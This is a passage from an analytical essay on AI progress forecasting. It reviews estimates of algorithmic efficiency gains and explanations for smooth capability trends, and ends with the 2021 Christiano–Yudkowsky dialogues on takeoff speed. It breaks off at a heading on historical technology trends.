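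It is unclear why the two sets of tasks differ so much. Some of METR's tasks last only seconds, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones, the slope was almost as steep. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the curve, but to explain the difference they would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5. About half of the job families show a clear decline, and the rest show no detectable decline. Even for computer and mathematical jobs, the slope is close to the overall average and much flatter than METR's.

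Mertens and colleagues find it a more promising explanation that METR's tasks tend to have one right answer, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways. The survey's format probably contributed too. Each example had to contain all the necessary information, and the model could not open files or ask questions and was told to answer in no more than 700 words. A job that takes a person several days often takes that long because of searching, waiting and false starts, most of which the survey removed. Mertens and colleagues respond that 84 percent of answers came in under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained the models. This only partly answers the objection, because an example that can be completed in 600 words may already have lost what made the job long. The rising-tide finding is good evidence about self-contained written work but weaker evidence about long projects.

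The initial selection also matters, because the survey excluded tasks that GPT-4 had classified as offering no potential time savings. The trend covers only five quarters, from mid-2024 to late 2025, so it does not allow a comparison with the years before reasoning models.

AI progress has been smoother by some measures than by others. With a fixed training method, loss falls along a curve that researchers have successfully extended over four orders of magnitude of compute. Broad averages of ability have also risen without enormous jumps, and a straight line on a suitable scale describes them well over a year or two. The evidence for a constant slope is much weaker. Since 2023, progress has sped up at least once, becoming two to three times faster in mathematics and programming, and a line fitted to earlier models would have missed the change. The evidence for smoothness is weakest for single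 abilities, some of which stagnate, jump or decline as models grow. Extending the current line for a broad index by one year therefore relies on a pattern with a decent record, but extending it by five years assumes that nothing like the arrival of reasoning models will happen again.

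## Do algorithmic advances come steadily or in a few large steps?

Forecasters often treat better methods as a steady percentage gain each year, on top of the growth in compute. The trend break that came with reasoning models is a reason to ask where that percentage comes from. The standard estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They put the effect of better methods between 2014 and 2023 at the equivalent of 22,000 times as much training compute. (The figure often appears with the dates 2012 to 2023, which is the period their data covers.)

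### A steady rate by assumption

Ho and colleagues gathered test results for 231 language models on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens T. To allow for better methods, they replaced both with effective quantities that grow with the publication date:

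effective N = N × e^(p × years)

effective T = T × e^(q × years)

Under this formula, a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × T, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate p + q. Fitting p and q to the recorded losses gives a doubling of effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, which later writers round to three.

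The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a similar rate over a little more than nine years, or between 14 and 15 doublings. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

The formula assumes steady progress, because p and q are the same in every year. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate had changed once, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the turning point. They estimated faster progress after each of these dates, but only the difference around 2017 was pronounced, and they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. They also tried versions in which better methods change the exponents of the scaling law, so the gains depend on the size of the model. Those versions fitted nearly as well as the preferred one, so the data on published models aren't enough to determine whether a fixed yearly rate is the right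 description.

The assumption affects how much credit individual inventions get. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was the biggest architectural change of the period. It can draw directly on all the earlier text in its window, whereas the older LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of the total gain therefore came from everything else.

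### Looking for the innovations behind the number

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of the remaining progress. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component at a time. They put older components back into a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. An older method of encoding the position of each word raised the compute needed by 44 percent, and an older activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) raised it by 17 percent. Moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, back to their original position raised it by 87 percent. A simpler optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, raised it by 67 percent. The choice between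 common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

Together, these gains were smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, not the 3.55 implied by the individual results. Comparing the modern Transformer with an LSTM, they predicted a 21.7-fold gain and measured a 7.9-fold one. They suggest that an old component works worse inside a modern design than it did among the parts it was built for. If so, multiplying the published gains of separate innovations will overstate progress.

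Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total for small models was about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the missing gains appear only at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted the same curve to each family:

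loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the irreducible error and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly the remaining error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so using them hardly changed how well the design scales.

The gap of 0.026 between the two exponents means that the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If the two models have the same loss and the Transformer then gets ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067) times its own compute, or about 24 times, to match the improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extending the curves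 to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77, roughly ten times the estimate from the fixed-rate formula.

The other large scale-dependent innovation was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that favoured larger models. Given ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

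Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of this change without running experiments, by assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice. By their formula, the change reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 arithmetic operations, 3.7 at the 1.3 × 10^22 they use for 2023, and about 18 at 10^24. Following the earlier advice would therefore have wasted little compute at first, but much more as training runs grew. It is unclear how many developers followed the 2020 advice, so the historical saving could be smaller.

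At the 2023 budget, the gains multiply as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, trained on the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The total they reconstructed is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference could come from better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that they did not count. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

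### How one switch can look like yearly progress

The choice of baseline explains why a steady yearly rate fitted the data so well, even if most of the gain came from two changes. Suppose a laboratory switches from LSTMs to Transformers and never changes its methods again. At the time of the switch, a Transformer needs a tenth of the compute that an LSTM does. Its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and the laboratory's compute rises tenfold every two years, so the advantage doubles every two years.

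| Year | Training compute | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the year-0 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 80 | 1 |

An analyst who compares each model with an LSTM will find that the laboratory's methods improved eightfold in six years, at a steady 41 percent a year. Using the year-0 Transformer as the baseline instead will show no improvement, because nobody at the laboratory has had a new idea since then.

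Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result from their own fits. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Both analysts agree about how good each model is, and disagree only about how much of the improvement to credit to methods. This disagreement doesn't affect forecasts that extend the combined trend, as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace. But if compute stops growing, the apparent gain of 41 percent a year from better methods will disappear too. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this steady growth, more than a steady supply of discoveries, may explain why algorithmic progress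 looked exponential.

### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of this argument is how far it extrapolates from its experiments. The models were tiny, and the 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude larger than theirs. OpenAI extrapolated across four orders of magnitude to predict GPT-4's loss, but it could check the prediction against the finished model, whereas nobody is going to train an LSTM with 10^22 operations to check this one.

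The total gain is also very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap by 25 percent in each direction while holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the loss at any point in the experimental range, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing accounted for most of the total in every case, so the finding that gains are concentrated is more robust to these changes than the estimated total of 3,360.

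Uneven tuning could also distort the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. As a precedent, Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long believed the simplest optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers, until others found settings that removed most of the difference.

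They may have understated the effect of scale, because they counted the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider it conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale. That seems fair for the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The claim is less certain for recent progress, because scale-dependent gains appear only when compute grows. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so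 something besides scale-dependent gains must have contributed.

### Small gains at a fixed scale

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows more clearly what researchers can achieve without additional compute. Since 2024, entrants have raced to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed data and hardware. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed the records and found that progress on models of this kind from 2019 to 2026 was consistent with a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. Most records beat the previous one by a modest factor, and almost all of the saving came from doing fewer operations rather than running the hardware more efficiently.

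Progress in the speedrun looks much more like a steady stream of improvements than a few large steps, but it is slower than the usual estimate of threefold a year. The competition's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, so some of the progress may not carry over to large models. The speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the experiments of Gundlach and his colleagues predict only a 2.85-fold gain for those years, though Gundlach thinks it likely that they missed some innovations.

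Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical still. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, core learning algorithms have improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another factor of 2 for tricks they left out. Improvements in how software uses particular chips have a ceiling, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time, so he counts them separately.

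As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about 43,000 dollars to train in 2019, while nanochat cost 73 dollars, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, software optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to exactly 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible and did not measure them. He also says he has no experience training language models. The example shows that a large fall in cost is compatible with slow progress in core algorithms, but not that progress was slow.

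Byrnes disagrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about fourfold a year. Over seven years that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible, although Amodei also said that progress had probably sped up. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a laboratory buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often and then fixes the problem, it may record the fix as an algorithmic gain and the chips as extra compute.

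### Is most of it better data?

Another explanation is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. The fixed-rate formula doesn't separate the two, because a model that learns more from each token may have a better algorithm or better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect, and that better data has had a much larger effect than most of them. His main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on good sets of problems.

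In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of the two from scratch with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, compared with only 3.7 for moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 one.

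Progress was uneven along both lines. The Pile, a large and diverse dataset, did much worse than the older and smaller one used for the 2019 baseline, probably because its medical papers, patents and computer code are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. As with the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together brought 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

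Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it kept large training runs from breaking down, which made more compute usable without saving any. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Data selection would then also be a scale-dependent innovation, with its advantage shrinking as models grow.

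How well data explains the progress also depends on what researchers measure. Gundlach estimates that using better text, but no more of it, has saved only a factor of 2 to 4 since GPT-2. Larger savings came from using data more sensibly, for example by not repeating the same text many times. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks, where developers can collect examples that resemble the test. Better data could therefore plausibly explain much of the recent rise in benchmark scores, but it is less likely to explain the missing gains in loss on Wikipedia articles.

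If data accounts for most progress, then progress may respond fairly predictably to spending, since companies can pay for more expert examples and practice problems. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and better selection from a fixed collection can improve the data only so far. Progress would then continue at its past rate only if further gains came from new or synthetic data.

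### From 1.3 to 60 times a year

Published estimates of the yearly gain differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. The highest are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to the levels the author trusted most.

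Such trend lines often rest on a few models, so small accidents of timing can produce absurd slopes. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. The slope also depends on which level of performance is measured. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved about every three weeks. In their work on the capabilities index, Ho and colleagues had too few suitable models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

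Catch-up estimates also include gains from distillation, which do not advance the frontier. A rate of 16 or 60 is therefore a better measure of how quickly others can imitate the best models than of how quickly the best models improve.

Formulas fitted to many models avoid the problem of too few data points but have a different bias. The formula behind the 22,000 assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates the rate of progress. If good methods let laboratories use less data, the formula underestimates the effect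 of data, attributes too much to the passage of time, and overestimates the rate of progress.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could appear as 16.5 or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the bias. One comparison suggests an overestimate. The exponent that describes the benefit of more data was about 0.04 in the fit to published models but around 0.37 in experiments with a fixed method. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high, or seven times using the original Chinchilla value of 0.28. If the error is ninefold, an estimated halving time of eight months should be six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons, including the sizes of the models.

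Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, has called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating. Yet his best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 was higher than his earlier estimate, at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The new figure covers all stages of training, including the gains from later training that the 2024 paper left out. He also noted that tenfold a year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and whose designs look fairly similar.

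The estimates imply very different values of the returns parameter r, which in a steady state equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled each year, because both staff and chips have grown at about that rate. If efficiency also triples each year, r = 1. The last column below applies the same assumption about effort to the other estimates, although they cover different years and effort did not grow equally fast in all of those years.

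| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Patel and Han | Public designs and datasets at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gains at growing compute, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
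| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, early 2026 | 10 | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The implied values of r fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which research could speed itself up and below which it would fade. Even the values in the middle of the table are hard to interpret. If much of a measured gain came from growing training runs, dividing the whole gain by research effort credits researchers with the effect of the extra compute and overstates r. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, r would not even be stable, because the same research effort produces larger gains when compute is growing. Byrnes's account allows for slow, fairly steady returns from everyday research, interrupted by rare inventions that no yearly rate could predict.

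Better measurements of past progress might not settle what to expect in the future. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because compute was growing so fast. With budgets quadrupling every year, researchers had little reason to look for methods that would make the most of a fixed amount of compute. We can't tell how many such methods exist from a record made while compute was growing. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make a different set of innovations possible, which would make the past rate of progress a weaker guide to the future rate. It leans towards expecting more room for improvement as compute grows, but is very uncertain.

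## Why can irregular discoveries add up to a smooth curve?

If a couple of inventions produced most of the gain in training efficiency, the even rise in broad measures of ability is surprising. At least five things could smooth the curve. Many small gains may average out, or the inputs to research may grow steadily. Researchers may move their effort to whatever is lagging. People may plot the measures that move gradually, and frequent releases may split a large gain into small ones. Several of these could be true at once, but some give much better reason than others to expect the curve to continue.

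### Many small gains

Suppose that research produces gains independently and at random times, at a constant average rate of n a year, and that each gain multiplies efficiency by the same factor. Each gain then adds the same amount to the logarithm of efficiency, so a year's progress in logs is proportional to the number of gains that year. That number has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √n, so the standard deviation of yearly progress is 1/√n of its mean. This is 10 percent for an average of a hundred gains a year and 100 percent for an average of one.

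The table applies this to a laboratory whose efficiency rises fourfold in a typical year.

| Gains a year | Size of each | Yearly variation, in logs | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.014× | 10% | 3.5× to 4.6× |
| 7.6 | 1.2× | 36% | 2.4× to 6.6× |
| 2 | 2× | 71% | 1.5× to 10.7× |
| 1 | 4× | 100% | 1× to 16× |

In the last row, more than a third of years would bring no progress at all.

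Dario Amodei guesses that progress is fourfold a year. In the same passage, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, he says that laboratories frequently find small gains of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and every once in a while a large one of about 10×. If every gain were 1.2×, fewer than eight a year would compound to fourfold, so yearly progress would vary by 36 percent even without the larger gains.

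The larger gains make progress much less regular. Amodei gives no frequencies, but suppose that a laboratory averages four gains of 1.2× a year, one of 2× every two years and one of 10× every eight years. Efficiency then rises about 3.9-fold a year. To find the variance of the yearly total, we multiply each size's yearly frequency by the squared logarithm of the gain and add the results. This gives a yearly variation of 75 percent, more than two equal gains a year would produce. The tenfold gains supply only a fifth of the average progress but nearly two thirds of the variance.

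The variation shrinks over longer periods, but only as a percentage of the mean. In this example, it falls to 33 percent of the mean over five years, but the expected total is then about 900-fold, and one standard deviation is a factor of nearly ten in either direction.

A forecaster also can't learn much about rare large gains from a period without any. If such gains arrive once every eight years on average, 54 percent of five-year periods will contain none. A forecaster who fitted a line to one of those periods would estimate progress at about 2.9-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold, and the data would fit the line closely enough to make the estimate seem reliable.

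Averaging smooths progress only if the gains arrive independently. It can't remove the effect of something that influences many of them at once, such as a shortage of chips or a new training method that makes dozens of improvements possible. If the rate of discovery itself varied by 30 percent from year to year, progress would vary by 32 percent even with a hundred small gains a year. Averaging is therefore a good reason to extrapolate when the gains are numerous, small and unrelated. The NanoGPT speedrun looks roughly like that, but the history of large language models does not, because it depends heavily on the Transformer.

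### Steady growth in inputs

Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which has grown more evenly than the supply of ideas. If training compute grew by its usual 4.1-fold every year in the example above, the yearly variation in effective compute would be 37 percent, half the variation in software alone. Growing compute can also produce years of apparent gains from a single discovery, as it did with the Transformer.

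Jumps can also come from uneven inputs. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before many people expected it. In a 2021 dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano attributes this largely to spending, since individual programmers had set the earlier records in Go before a large laboratory took up the problem. He would also expect less continuity in AI as a whole if the industry had spent $100 billion on research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

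If steady inputs explain the smooth curve, extrapolating the curve is as safe as extrapolating the inputs. A sudden rise or fall in funding would then break the trend.

### Effort moves to whatever is lagging

Individual methods tend to follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, and then slow again as the method approaches its limit. A long exponential trend may consist of many such curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. It isn't obvious why the next method should arrive in time to continue the trend. Perhaps researchers look hardest for a new method when progress on the old one slows.

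Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the history of long inputs to language models. The original Transformer could in principle process text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. A change in 2019 solved the memory problem but made the models somewhat worse. Researchers then worked on that weakness, and a series of later designs recovered most of the lost performance while keeping the memory savings.

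Byrnes suggests a similar reason why the Chinchilla correction came only in 2022, which is that researchers found the mistake fairly soon after it began to matter. (He adds that finding it was expensive, because it took many large training runs.)

Of the five explanations, this one best supports extrapolation, because the trend doesn't depend on any particular idea. It also suggests why people who forecast from a list of obstacles are often too pessimistic. Their list includes what is blocking the current method but not the ways around it that nobody has found yet.

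Still, researchers can only shift their effort to problems that someone has noticed and knows how to attack. The essayist Gwern, in a comment on the dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano, also describes progress as a stack of S-curves (sigmoids), but warns that "if the next sigmoid doesn't show up, progress doesn't happen." If several methods reach their limits together, or the only known replacement needs far more compute than anyone can buy, progress will fall below the trend however hard people work.

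### Measures that happen to move gradually

Some of the smoothness may come from the choice of what to plot. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where the companies choose which benchmark results to highlight. They can drop a test once it stops being informative, and others can draw long trends only on the tests that remain in use. This doesn't mean that companies deliberately pick smooth curves.

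Tests with a gradual slope stay informative for longer. In the ECI formula, a model's expected score rises from 10 to 90 percent as its ability increases by 4.4/α points, where α is the benchmark's slope. That is 21 points for ARC-AGI and 55 for WeirdML. If ability rises ten points a year, this takes about two years on ARC-AGI and more than five on WeirdML. A collection of long-running benchmark charts will therefore overrepresent gradual slopes, even if nobody intended it to.

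Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, takes this suspicion further. In a second dialogue from 2021, he tells Christiano and Cotra that "trend lines permit anything", because after any event someone can search the past for a line that leads to it.

A measure chosen because it has been smooth is the weakest basis for extrapolation. Some of that smoothness was probably luck, so the next few points should be rougher than the last few. Christiano points out that this objection doesn't apply to his trend for computer Go, because it comes from a report written well before AlphaGo.

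### Large gains in small instalments

Researchers also influence how much of a gain appears at once. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt looks at ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. The record on it had improved smoothly for about seven years, but he lists only about ten important factors behind the improvement, and one of them is simply more compute.

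Another example is batch normalisation, an earlier relative of the normalisation steps in Transformers. Removing it from a current model would greatly worsen its performance, even if someone retuned the rest of the model. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent. Greenblatt thinks the researchers had little reason to continue once they had beaten the record, which would leave the rest of the gain to come gradually in later papers. He allows that some advances, such as ResNet, beat the record by a wide margin, but thinks such cases are uncommon.

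ImageNet is an awkward example because its scores were already close to the ceiling. Some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, so no model can be expected to reach zero error, and even a major advance could improve the scores only slightly. This may be part of the reason batch normalisation improved them so little.

Companies can divide a gain in the same way. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI coding tools to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". If a laboratory found a tenfold gain and spread it evenly over eight successive releases, customers would see eight gains of about 1.33× each.

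A line through public releases may well predict the next public release, but this kind of smoothness depends on people's incentives and could vanish if those incentives changed. If a laboratory kept its best systems to itself for two years and then released one, a large jump would appear on every public chart, even if the laboratory's internal progress had been gradual. A real jump inside a laboratory might also never appear on a public chart. Greenblatt warns against assuming that smooth benchmarks imply smooth progress in a future where much more money is at stake.

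### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The two dialogues from 2021 are mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having enormous ones. Yudkowsky had debated the subject with Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Christiano expects a much faster but still continuous change. As a test of this view, he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

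Christiano's argument starts from competition. If a very powerful AI would be worth a fortune, a slightly worse one would have been worth less, but still a lot, a little earlier, and someone would have paid to build it. So by the time an AI can do something dramatic, cruder systems should already have been doing much the same thing more slowly. Individual projects can improve suddenly when someone tells them about a trick they had missed, but the leading projects rarely do, because they have already used the easy tricks. As a field grows, each new idea also becomes a smaller part of the total, and Christiano says of deep learning that the "law of large numbers is doing its thing".

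Yudkowsky grants that something crude nearly always comes first, but denies that its effect has to be proportionate. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but those did not fly 80 percent as well. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001 times the size, the reaction grows until something stops it. A small, continuous change in the design can therefore produce an abrupt change in the result.

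He also doubts that investors will have funded every promising approach. He thinks important technologies often begin at the edge of a large field, where too few people are working for their efforts to overlap. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were spending money on better software, but hardly any were trying to build a similar system.

Christiano replies that Go is just the kind of field where he would expect jumps, because few people had been working on it and a better Go program was not worth much. His best guess is that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which is enough to count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where far more people were working, he sees slow, laborious progress with no comparable leap.

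This reply depends on how a field is defined. Go was uncrowded, but it belonged to the crowded fields of games and machine learning. Powered flight was fairly uncrowded in 1903, but flight was crowded if balloons and airships count. After any jump, a defender of Christiano's view could define the field narrowly enough that it looks empty. Smoothness might also cause crowding, because fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract large numbers of people. In that case, spending heavily on a field with a few large discoveries left would bring those discoveries sooner but wouldn't make them smaller.

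They also disagree about what a smooth line can predict. When Christiano proposes to measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asks, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" A discussion of GPT-3 below the first dialogue illustrates his concern. One commenter plotted language models' performance on the Penn Treebank and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern answered that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on that test. People were astonished by abilities such as picking up a new task from a few examples, which nobody had predicted from the trend line.

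Yudkowsky's older example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in a 1988 book that a ten-million-dollar supercomputer would have the computing power of a human brain before 2010. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec was right about the hardware curve but misjudged what it meant, because nobody had the algorithms to go with the hardware. Christiano reads the book as predicting human-equivalent machines in about 40 years, which would make it one of the better forecasts of its time. Two careful readers disagree about what Moravec forecast, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight.

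Christiano's best answer is to ask Yudkowsky for predictions, and he offers to bet on revenue, benchmark scores, wages or almost anything else Yudkowsky names. He argues that if Yudkowsky's view is no better at predicting any of these, it shouldn't get credit when something surprising happens. The demand is fair, and Yudkowsky only partly meets it. He expects some trends to break upwards but can't say which, and he too would usually extrapolate a trend with a few years of data. The two therefore agree about most of the near future, so it is hard to tell from events which of them is right.

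They did find one disagreement, over whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance, while Christiano first said 4 percent and later 8. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. That counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought it unlikely.

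Later research on language models also slightly supports Yudkowsky's view. Christiano estimated that well-maintained LSTMs needed only about three times as much compute as Transformers (Christiano and colleagues). Gundlach and colleagues found a larger gap that widened with scale, although uneven tuning may have exaggerated it. The Chinchilla correction, for whatever reason, also went undiscovered for two years at the centre of a well-funded field, which is some evidence against the idea that the leading projects have already found all the easy improvements.

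In the discussion that followed the dialogues, Christiano put about 30 percent on a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. He put 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky imagines. Anyone who extrapolates because of Christiano's argument for smooth progress should probably be at least as uncertain as he is.

His argument is also stronger against jumps than against changes in the trend. The first version of a new method is often no better, or only slightly better, than the mature method it will replace, so there may be no jump in a crowded field when it arrives. If the new method then improves faster, the slope changes, as it did with reasoning models. Competition gives developers a reason to exploit such a method as soon as they see it, which makes the next release easier to predict but doesn't keep the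 slope at its old value.

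## How often do steady technological trends jump or break?

AI's record is too short to show how often its trends jump or change slope, but many older technologies have long records. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, searched these records for sudden jumps. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, at Oxford, tested how well past cost trends predict later costs.

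### A search for sudden jumps

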